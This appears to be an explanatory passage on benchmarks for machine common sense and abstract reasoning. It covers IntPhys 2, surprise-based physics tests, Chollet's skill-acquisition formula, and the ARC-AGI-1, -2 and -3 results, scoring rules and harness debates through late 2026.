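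Judging by earlier experiments such as Woodward's, infants do better, but in 2021 the comparison was still indirect because infants had not yet watched BIB's own videos. Gandhi and colleagues expect that infants would need only the eight introductory videos, not thousands of practice episodes. But infants in such experiments have already spent months watching people reach for things.

A year later, *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) instead presented a probabilistic model of agents and their goals. Its designers built in the distinction between agents and the trials they appear in, which is part of what the networks had failed to learn. The benchmark allows such built-in knowledge.

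### From IntPhys to IntPhys 2

DARPA funded BIB through its Machine Common Sense programme. The programme's first evaluation used the benchmark described in *IntPhys* (2018), which consists of videos of physical events. Systems could train only on videos of physically possible events, and then had to score each test video for plausibility. The benchmark tested whether systems could detect when an object failed to persist, keep its shape or move continuously.

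The original IntPhys benchmark eventually became saturated, meaning that top systems scored so high that it no longer separated them. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) replaced its plain videos with 1,416 more realistic ones, in which obstacles or a moving camera often temporarily hide the important object. It also added a fourth principle, that solid objects don't pass through each other.

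The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick in the way. The ball can bounce off the brick but not roll through it, and without the brick it can roll straight on but not suddenly change direction. Each movement therefore appears once as possible and once as impossible, so a system can't score well just by treating one movement as suspicious.

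| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | – | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 are Meta's video-prediction models, and the other two are general-purpose models that answer questions about a video. Guessing would give 50%. The comparison is somewhat uneven because each human score is a majority vote of three people, which removes some individual mistakes, and each model's score on the main set is the best of several runs. Neither choice could explain a gap of 35 points or more. To limit contamination, Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* scores submissions on the held-out set without publishing the answers.

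More recent published scores are not much higher. *PhysMRV* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asked four openly available models whether the events in the main set were possible, and they scored between 48% and 50%. Giving them relevant physical rules and examples raised this to between 50% and 54%. One of the four called almost every event plausible. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) obtained roughly 55% to 68% from several video models by training a simple classifier on their internal activity. This shows that some of the information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. These models are all fairly small or specialised, so their scores don't show how the leading general-purpose models of late 2026 would do.

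### Right answers for the wrong reason

A system may pass any of these tests by using surface cues, features that accompany the right answer but are unrelated to the ability being tested. Animal psychologists have long worried about this. A rat in a maze meant to test its memory may find the food by smell, so experimenters have to control for odours.

*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested V-JEPA 2 on videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. The ball stopped at the height of the platform in half of the videos and kept falling in the other half. Stopping is physically possible only over the platform, and continuing to fall is possible only over the gap.

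On average the model made larger errors when the ball stopped, whether or not stopping was possible. With a fixed cut-off for calling an event impossible, its accuracy was 80.7% over the gap and 27.1% over the platform. A researcher who tested only the gap might have concluded that the model understood support, but its average accuracy across both cases was 53.9%, which is close to guessing. This is why sets of four videos like those in IntPhys 2 are useful.

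Researchers can also check where in the picture the error occurs. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) tested a version of V-JEPA trained on video from cameras worn by young children. Early in training, the model got 66 of 150 pairs right when they averaged the error over the whole picture. In 19 of those 66, the error at the place where the physics broke gave the wrong answer, but errors elsewhere outweighed it. In another 24 pairs, the model was right at that place but wrong overall. By the end of training, the two measures agreed on about 89% of pairs. Research on infants has a similar problem, since total looking time can hide a reaction to one part of a scene.

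For comparison, researchers can also change something that shouldn't matter. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) compares a model's error when an object teleports with its error when something in the scene changes colour. In one simulated environment, the existing model LeWM reacted about equally to both, while the paper's new model reacted much more strongly to teleportation.

The strictest of these controls come from *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which asks models to generate what happens next instead of measuring their surprise. In one of two nearly identical starting pictures, a box rests slightly further over the edge of a table, so it falls in that one and stays put in the other. A model has to get both futures right. Random guessing would score 25%, but the best of 11 video models averaged 18.3%. The models did worse than guessing partly because a model that produces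 the same outcome for both pictures always fails.

A model that predicts two different outcomes might still be responding to any small change in the picture. To test for this, Luo and colleagues also moved the box the same distance without crossing the tipping point. The video models changed their predictions about as often after these moves as after the move that crossed it.

Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, which answered in text, changed its prediction after 61% of the decisive moves but only 15% of the harmless ones. A coding agent that measured distances in the picture came close to the true tipping point. Since the pictures contained the necessary information and other systems could use it, the low scores of video models are poor evidence about AI in general.

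### Learning a first word

Most of these tests show what a subject already knows about objects and agents, but little about how it learned this. Park (2020), in *A Definition and a Test for Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, proposes testing the learning itself. An agent starts with no language in a simulated nursery with a crib, toys and a caregiver. Park considers learning even part of a language there, without explicit rewards for getting words right, enough to show that the agent has the capability for human-level AI.

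Park's example is the word "water". The agent has a sensor for thirst, and when the reading gets high enough, a built-in instinct makes it cry. The caregiver brings water and says "Water!", and the agent drinks. After many repetitions, it connects the sound with the sight of water and the relief of thirst. Eventually it might say "Wada", and the caregiver would bring water, but the agent would get no points for saying the word.

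Park rules out such points because they would bypass what Park considers special about human language, which is that it lets people learn from others' experience. Someone who hears that cola is a dark, sparkling drink that tastes good will then treat it much as if they had tasted it. To learn from that sentence, an agent needs to connect words to rewards as well as to objects. Park also argues that an interactive nursery is necessary, citing research in which infants picked up Chinese from a tutor in person but not from a recording.

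The test is meant to take fewer resources than the robot college student and similar proposals, which assume that the agent already has language and require people to run them. The paper also offers a proof that the test is sufficient. According to the proof, an agent that can learn one new description without relying on existing language skills can keep learning new ones until it can describe any experience.

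However, the proof relies on a key step that it doesn't establish, because learning one word doesn't guarantee that an agent can learn the next, let alone grammar or a story about something that happened to someone else. A dog may learn to expect a walk when it hears "walk", but it will never learn to follow a description of somebody else's holiday. Passing with a few words would be evidence of some ability to learn from experience, and passing with a much larger vocabulary would be stronger evidence.

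The nursery covers development only up to about 12 months, and Park expects it to teach just a few first words if it succeeds. The hardest part of building it is programming a caregiver who responds sensibly to whatever the agent does. Today's language models can't take the test as they are, because they already know the word for water.

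## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: learning a rule from a few examples

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which Chollet released in 2019, consists of small puzzles made of coloured squares. The puzzles contain no words, so a model cannot rely on words it already knows. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples. The original set is now called ARC-AGI-1, and a harder set from 2025 is called ARC-AGI-2.

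Chollet designed the puzzles to go with his definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. Under his formula, a system scores lower if it needs more built-in knowledge or more practice to reach the same level of skill.

### Dividing skill by its cost

The definition measures knowledge by the length of computer programs. The algorithmic complexity of a piece of data s, written H(s), is the length of the shortest program that outputs s. H(s | r) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s when given r, so it is small if r already contains most of the information needed to produce s.

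Let Sol be the shortest program that does a certain task to a required level of skill, θ. Chollet first defines a system's priors, which are what it knows about the task before it starts learning:

P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS₀)] / H(Sol)

IS₀ is the system in its initial state, and P is the fraction of the solution that this state already supplies. Irrelevant knowledge hardly raises P, so a system that knows a lot about chess isn't penalized for it when the task is making coffee.

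Experience is the relevant information that training offers, added up over every step t:

E = Σₜ [H(Sol | ISₜ) − H(Sol | ISₜ, dataₜ)] / H(Sol)

At each step, only information the learner doesn't yet know counts. If the learner fails to absorb something and needs to see it again, that information counts twice.

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond its training examples:

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) / H(Sol)

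TrainSol is the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly, and GD is the fraction of the real solution that neither TrainSol nor the initial system contains. In Chollet's example, the training examples are two labelled points on a line, −0.75 ("false") and 0.15 ("true"). One of the simplest rules that fit is "true if above zero", but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

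The intelligence of a system is then

I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)]

where ω is the value placed on the task. The sum runs over curricula C, the possible sequences of training that bring the system up to the required skill, and p(C) is the probability of each.

For example, if a task's shortest solution is 1,000 bits long and ω, θ and p(C) are all 1, two learners that each start with 300 of the bits have a P of 0.3. The training examples supply another 500 bits, which leaves 200 missing and makes GD 0.2. The quick learner absorbs the 500 bits the first time, so E is 0.5 and the result is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The slow learner has to see them twice, so E is 1.0 and the result is about 0.15. A third system has the whole solution built in, so its skill is perfect, but its result is zero because GD is zero.

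Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system. Mathematicians have proved that no program can work out H for every string, and P, E and GD all depend on H. Finding a short solution shows only that the shortest one is no longer than that. For a large language model, calculating P would mean measuring how much information billions of weights contain about the solution to one puzzle. Researchers could estimate the averages over tasks and curricula by sampling, and can measure skill by repeated testing, but they have to choose ω themselves.

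Chollet offers the formula as a guide for designing tests, without insisting it is the only valid definition. He leaves the cost of computing out of it, which became a problem once systems used tens of dollars' worth of computing on a single puzzle.

### A puzzle solved step by step

Each example in an ARC puzzle is a pair of grids, one before the rule applies and one after. A grid has up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The solver then receives a new "before" grid and has to produce the "after" grid with every cell correct. People see colours, while language models usually receive digits that stand for them. In this invented puzzle, 0 is the black background:

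```
Example 1              Example 2              Test
before     after       before     after       before
0 0 0 2    0 0 0 0     6 0 0 0    0 0 0 0     0 0 4 4
3 3 0 0    2 2 0 0     0 0 0 2    0 0 0 6     0 0 4 4
3 0 0 0    2 0 0 0     0 0 2 2    0 0 6 6     0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0     0 0 0 2    0 0 0 6     3 0 0 0
```

1. In Example 1, the three-cell shape stays where it is but changes from 3 to 2, and the single cell disappears.
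2. "Shapes turn into 2s" would explain this. But in Example 2 the shape starts as 2s and ends as 6s, so that rule is wrong.
3. In both examples, the shape takes the colour of the single cell, which then disappears.
4. Another rule also fits both examples: paint the shape in whatever colour appears in the top row, then clear the top row. In the test grid the square is in the top row and the single cell is at the bottom, so the two rules give different answers.
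5. A solver that thinks in terms of objects will choose the rule in step 3. It turns the square into 3s and clears the single cell.

In Chollet's terms, the solver is the intelligent system, and the rule it comes up with is a "skill program" that could handle any number of similar grids. He attributes skill to the rule and intelligence to the system that came up with it.

### Core knowledge and secret puzzles

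ARC is designed to hold experience and prior knowledge constant, because the formula can't measure them. Every solver gets the same few examples, which limits experience. The puzzles require only core knowledge, so knowing chemistry or English shouldn't help.

This limits what a puzzle requires, but a developer can still prepare a system specifically for ARC, so some of the puzzles have to stay secret. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chollet published 800 of the original 1,000 puzzles and held back the rest. For ARC-AGI-2, the guide *Navigating ARC-AGI* lists about 1,000 public training puzzles, 120 public evaluation puzzles and 120 "semi-private" ones.

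The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run competitions on the puzzles, uses the semi-private set to test commercial models. These run on their owners' computers, so the foundation has to send the puzzles outside its own systems. Prizes depend on a fully private set, which contestants' programs have to solve offline. Under the 2026 rules, published in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the public standings during the contest came from the semi-private set and the final ranking from the private one. Contestants could adjust their programs in response to their score in the public standings, but not their final score.

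The puzzles are harder for people than they may look. People averaged 64% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set, though a typical puzzle takes a person only about 30 seconds. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles take about 300 seconds. The foundation tested them on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that humans could solve every one, but an average person wouldn't necessarily solve them all.

### From 20% to 91%

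The first public competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the winning method as brute-force program search. The developer writes a library of small operations, such as rotating a shape or changing its colour, and the computer tries combinations until one reproduces all the examples. Much of the relevant knowledge therefore comes from the developer, through the library. This approach dominated for another three years.

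In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights during the test. For the puzzle above, such a system could hide the answer to Example 2, train to predict it from Example 1, then do the reverse. Rotating the grids or exchanging colours produces more training data from the same two examples. Unlike most agents, which run with frozen weights, this system stores what it learns from the puzzle in its weights.

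In December 2024 the foundation tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 on a different set of 100 puzzles. It scored 76% at low effort and 88% at high effort, according to Beger and colleagues. o3 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering, and it solved the puzzles without any change to its weights. Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough". The foundation points out that language models that answer without such reasoning still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. This suggests that the puzzles test an ability that models don't gain just by training on more text.

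ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but solvers may have to apply several rules in sequence or work out what a symbol in the grid stands for. Scores fell sharply. The 2025 competition drew 1,455 teams, and the winning team, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, scored 24%. The team trained a fairly small model on artificially generated puzzles and added test-time training. ARC Prize puts the cost at 20 cents per puzzle.

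Commercial systems scored higher but cost far more to run. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45% on the semi-private set at $77.16 per puzzle, while a system from the company Poetiq scored 54% at $30.57. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) write in *ARC Prize 2025* that the main advance of 2025 was the refinement loop, in which a system keeps revising its solution to a puzzle.

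On 4 December 2026 the foundation announced that Yi-Chia Chen, competing under the name Fields Model, had scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% target, which nobody had reached in the previous two competitions. *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same score and says it won Chen the Grand Prize.

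*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another highly ranked entry, which used a freely available Chinese language model compressed to run on four modest graphics processors. Several copies of the model separately write and test programs that might turn each "before" grid into its "after" grid. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. As in 2020, it searches for a program, but the model now writes the candidates instead of combining operations from a developer's list. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

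Commercial models have scored slightly higher. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 as of November 2026. On ARC-AGI-1, ten models share the top score of 98.5%, so that test is saturated. ARC-AGI-2 also has little room left for improvement.

### Unintended rules

Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute doubts that high scores show humanlike abstract reasoning, because models may get the right grid with a rule that the designers did not intend. For the invented puzzle, one such rule uses digit counts and ignores objects. It changes the most common digit (apart from 0) into the least common one, and erases the cells that originally had the least common digit. This rule works on both examples and the test, but it would fail on a grid with five single cells of one colour around a four-cell square, where it would recolour the single cells and erase the square.

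Beger and colleagues looked for rules of this kind with ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles that each focus on a concept such as "inside and outside". They asked three reasoning models to write a rule with each answer, then judged whether the rule was wrong, correct and intended, or correct but unintended, meaning it fitted the examples without using the concept.

In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the number that encodes each colour, and removed the first two. That worked on the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 listed the colour numbers that appear least often, sorted them and took the second smallest, which happened to be right.

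The models were about as accurate as people, but the best models' rules captured the intended concept considerably less often than people's did. Given the puzzles as text, o3 at medium effort got 77.1% right on its first attempt, Gemini 66.0% and Claude 60.2%, compared with 73.0% for people. This was a large advance on the 25% that GPT-4 scored in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023).

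When the tasks were given as pictures instead of text, accuracy understated the models' ability to abstract rather than overstating it. o3's accuracy at medium effort fell to 5.6%, or 29.2% when it could write and run code, but a substantial share of the models' rules were the intended ones. The models often struggled to apply a good rule, partly because they misjudged the size of the grid.

A model's stated rule might not be how it found the answer, but the answer followed from the rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked. A more basic objection is that Chollet's formula doesn't require human concepts, only a program that works in future situations. A model that receives digits can't know that their order is meaningless, whereas a person looking at colours is never tempted to use that order. Beger and colleagues say they don't regard unintended rules as incorrect. By Chollet's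 standard, the important question is whether such rules fail on new grids.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles of the same type for *ConceptARC at Scale*, each with ten test grids. The best of the freely available language models they tested got 63.48% of the grids right, but no model got all ten right on as many as 24% of the puzzles. If a model with that score always had either the right rule or a useless one, and applied it without mistakes, it would solve all ten grids in about 63% of puzzles. If it had the same independent chance of getting each grid right, the figure would be about 1%. The actual result is between the two, as expected if many rules work on some grids and fail on others. However, careless mistakes would also lower it, since one wrong cell makes a grid wrong.

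The same researchers found evidence inside the models that partly answers the criticism. Puzzles that involve the same operation, such as moving or recolouring something, produce similar internal activity even when their rules are quite different. The models therefore do seem to form abstractions that carry over from one puzzle to another, but these correspond more to operations than to the concepts the benchmark was built around, such as "inside and outside". The study did not include the leading commercial models.

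### Practising on millions of similar puzzles

Keeping the test puzzles secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but not from practising on huge numbers of nearly identical puzzles. The foundation describes how a developer could have a model generate new puzzles, solve them and check the solutions automatically, then train it on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, which may cover the possibilities so densely that the secret ones contain little new.

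The foundation believes that this has happened with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is its own test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The instructions didn't mention ARC or specify which colour each digit stood for, but the model still used ARC's colour code in its reasoning, referring to green as 3 and magenta as 6.

This is good evidence that Gemini 3 had seen a lot of ARC material. It is weaker evidence that Gemini 3 was trained on millions of artificial puzzles, because public puzzles and code for displaying them have been online for years, and a model could have learned the colour code from those. It also doesn't show how many of the puzzles Gemini 3 would have solved without having seen such material. Artificial puzzles clearly help, though, since the 2025 winner used them openly.

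In Chollet's formula, this kind of practice becomes part of the initial system, which raises P and lowers GD, so the measured intelligence falls even though the test score rises. The foundation still maintains that reasoning models can adapt somewhat to unfamiliar tasks, and says the two benchmarks detected this ability when it first appeared. Its remedy for such practice is to make the secret puzzles differ in kind from the public ones, and it has since moved to interactive games without instructions.

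Another approach limits the system's prior knowledge. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half, using only ARC's own puzzles with the test answers hidden. It scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde argues that ARC is far from saturated as a test of learning from little data if we exclude language models and systems that rely on artificial puzzles or human hints.

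Case and Danger used no neural network in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program searches for short rules using hand-written detectors for core knowledge, and solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles in about 30 seconds of computing per puzzle. The detectors are priors too, but anyone can read them and see what they contribute, which isn't possible with the weights of a large model.

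By Chollet's measure, low scores like these could represent more intelligence than GPT-6.2's 95.8%, although nobody can calculate P well enough to check. These scores are also improving. Faisal reports that in 2026 a model trained from scratch with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 standings.

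## ARC-AGI-3: learning an unexplained game

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, uses 135 small computer games without instructions to test how well a solver learns when it has to get its own examples. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver receives a few examples and can study them for as long as it likes. Outside tests, learners mostly have to get their own examples, and each attempt uses up time or materials. For example, someone may waste a cup of coffee finding out what a button on an unfamiliar coffee machine does.

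### How the games work

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each turn, the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell, and the grid changes in response. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. People see the colours, while models receive the grid as text, with a short prompt saying that they are playing a game and the goal is to win. Nobody tells the people or the models what the keys do, what the shapes are or what counts as winning.

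In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe several of the public games, including one code-named ls20. The player carries a symbol to a target, and the two have to match. One kind of marker rotates the symbol and another changes its colour. The player has limited energy, and each refuelling station works only once. On level 5 the rotation marker moves, so the player has to time contact with it. A newcomer has to discover all this by moving about and watching what changes.

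The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, lists four abilities the games should test. In ls20, exploration means touching a strange marker to see what happens, and modelling means working out that it always rotates the symbol. Goal-setting means inferring, without being sure, that the symbol should match the target. Planning and execution means finding a route that achieves this before the energy runs out, and changing the route when something unexpected happens.

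Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what earlier levels introduced instead of just getting bigger. A player who got through level 2 by luck will probably need to understand what it introduced by level 5.

The designers allowed the games to draw only on core knowledge, so they contain no letters or numbers, no pictures of familiar things such as keys or flowers, and no conventions such as green for "go". Each game also had to be new. To check this, the designers asked whether one program could solve two games with at most half the combined length of two separate programs. If it could, the games were probably too alike. This check roughly applies the program-length idea in Chollet's definition of intelligence.

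A player might also win by pressing keys at random. To guard against this, the designers had automated players make up to a million random moves, and required every level after the tutorial to remain unbeaten. They also mapped the states a player could reach in a level and capped the chance of a random win at 1 in 10,000. Tutorials are allowed to be easier to win at random. For example, a random player beats the first level of ls20 once in 355 tries.

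This precaution was a response to a 2025 trial with three secret games. The winning program scored 12.58% by predicting which actions would change the picture and trying as many of them as possible. The runner-up built a map of the states it had visited. Both programs relied mostly on finding a winning combination by chance, which isn't what the designers wanted to measure.

Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private. As before, the semi-private games are for commercial models and the fully private ones are for the prize competition. ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public puzzles for every private one, which gave developers plenty to practise on. Most ARC-AGI-3 games are secret, and the designers deliberately made them different in kind from the public ones.

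### Counting moves

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), and it compares the number of actions an AI needs with the number a person needs. For each level that the AI finishes, the level score is

S = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

where a is the AI's number of actions and h is the human baseline for that level. The technical report's formula applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but its text gives the maximum as 115%. ARC Prize's current rules agree with the text, so a level can earn at most 1.15.

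Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, and the score for the game is the weighted average. In this invented game with five levels, the AI gets stuck on the last one:

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 3 |
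| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 60 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 15, so the game's score is 5.5/15, or 36.7%. A game's score is capped at the finished levels' share of the total weight, which is 10/15 for the four levels finished here. An AI that fails level 5 can therefore get at most 66.7%, even if it earns 1.15 on every other level. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores.

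Squaring penalizes extra actions heavily. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The foundation scores each level separately because levels differ widely in length. In the game vc33, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 fewer than five, so a score based on total actions would mostly reflect level 6.

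In Chollet's terms, RHAE penalizes experience, since learners choose their own examples and each one counts against their score. Thinking time doesn't count, so a model can reason for an hour between two moves without lowering its score. The score also isn't adjusted for what the model knew beforehand.

To save money, the foundation also stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level that takes that many actions would earn at most 4%. This is true of the level itself, but levels are played in order, so a model that is slow to understand level 3 also loses its chance at every later level, and later levels count most toward the score.

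### What "100% solvable" means

At launch, the foundation announced that humans could solve 100% of the games, while the best AI models scored below 1%. The two percentages are not on the same scale, as The Decoder warned at the time.

The 100% means that at least two people finished every game. The foundation tested members of the public in San Francisco in 90-minute sessions and paid them about $130 plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game once, without practice. If fewer than two of them finished it, the foundation returned the game to its developer or removed it from the benchmark.

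A typical person did much worse than 100%. The figures in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 wins in 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%. All ten players finished r11l, but only two of 12 finished sp80, and two of 14 finished bp35. Some players may have given up. Across all the games the foundation tested, half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, although players could take at least 20.

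The human baseline is also higher than a typical person's performance, because it comes only from players who finished the level. If five players finish, the third-best sets the baseline, however many others got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

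In a forum post, momom2 calls the launch claim "basically p-hacking" (choosing statistics to get the desired result). The objection is that the foundation takes its baseline from successful players, then heavily penalises anything below it. This is a fair criticism of the claim, since a reader could easily conclude that an ordinary person scores 100%. It is a weaker criticism of the benchmark, because successful players are the right comparison if the question is whether an AI can learn a game as efficiently as someone who managed to learn it.

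The original baseline was even stricter because it used the second-best player on each level. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the foundation replaced this with the median on 14 April and raised the maximum level score from 1 to 1.15. It changed the baseline after finding a level where an unlucky early choice ruled out the shortest solution, so a lucky player could set a baseline that skill alone couldn't match. Together, the two changes raised scores by only about half a point.

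### Low scores and a rule against outside help

The first official results, on the semi-private games, were 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.20% for GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for Grok 4.20. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

The models took these tests with almost no harness, a deliberate choice that followed an experiment before the launch. The foundation had hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest of the public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. A harness from Duke University let Claude Opus 4.6 write code to search its record of past moves. This raised the model's score on a variant of the game tr87 from 0% to 97.1%. On bp35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

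The foundation concluded that models could read the text grids well enough, since one scored almost perfectly on tr87 in that format. It also concluded that a harness that works on familiar games may not help at all with an unfamiliar one, so a high score with a specially built harness may mostly reflect the intelligence of the people who built it. A different example would support the second conclusion better, because bp35 is also among the hardest public games for people.

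The foundation therefore decided that its official leaderboard would only cover models that, like a person arriving at the testing centre, had no special preparation for the games. Developers could report results with custom harnesses on a separate community leaderboard, which the foundation doesn't normally verify. The foundation expected the best general ideas from those harnesses to end up in commercial models anyway. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, began as a technique that outside researchers applied to GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's own models.

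### What the model gets to remember

In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, far better than any earlier model. But a score this low puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics and completed the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. The company examined how Sol played and found two problems with the official harness.

First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans or insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Second, once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold at most 42 grids. On a long level, the dropped messages could include those in which the model had learned what a key does.

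OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, compaction, summarises the older part of a conversation instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. The Decoder reports that the foundation defended its approach, saying leaving out settings specific to one company keeps the comparison fair.

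Both sides had a point. A model with frozen weights keeps only what its harness carries forward, so a harness that discards the model's reasoning also discards much of what it learned. The human testers kept their memories throughout. But if every company uses its own memory system, a difference between two scores may come from the memory systems rather than the models.

In September the foundation began reporting two scores. ARC Prize's testing policy describes them as answers to different questions:

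- The Standard harness is the same minimal interface for every model. The model can carry forward notes that it chooses to write, for as long as the game lasts.
- The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed, such as preserved reasoning and compaction.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first model to receive both scores. It scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter on the semi-private games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The later figures in this table come from Faisal's account of the foundation's December results, and the score for Claude Opus 5 comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

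| Model | First result (2026) | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. With the same harness, the scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still a very large improvement in under two months.

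The harness can also change which model scores highest. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the Standard harness, at 81.2%. On ARC Prize's list of each model's best result, it scores 97.7%, behind GPT-6.2's 100%. So Anthropic's model seems better when it has only its own notes, while OpenAI's has a slight lead when each company's memory system is available.

The Provider Adapter score seems the better measure of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, because it comes closer to the conditions that people had. Memory accounts for a surprising amount of the result. TNW notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort at "none", compared with 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Standard score measures a narrower but useful ability to tell what will matter later and write it down.

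### How well the top models play

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. According to the foundation, the model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan moves. This looks like the modelling the benchmark was meant to test.

More reasoning made Astra cheaper to run. With the Standard harness, a run at medium effort cost $48,090 and scored 38.6%, while a run at maximum effort cost $26,098 and scored 62.7%. At maximum effort, the model reasoned more at each turn but needed far fewer turns. With the adapter, the 99.9% run cost $18,817. The foundation runs each test only once, so small differences between scores mean little, such as the slightly higher score at high effort than at maximum effort with the adapter.

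The best run cost about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers less than $20 per game, and estimates that the electricity to power a human brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. RHAE doesn't count these costs, so an agent could beat people at ARC-AGI-3 while being much less efficient than they are in other ways.

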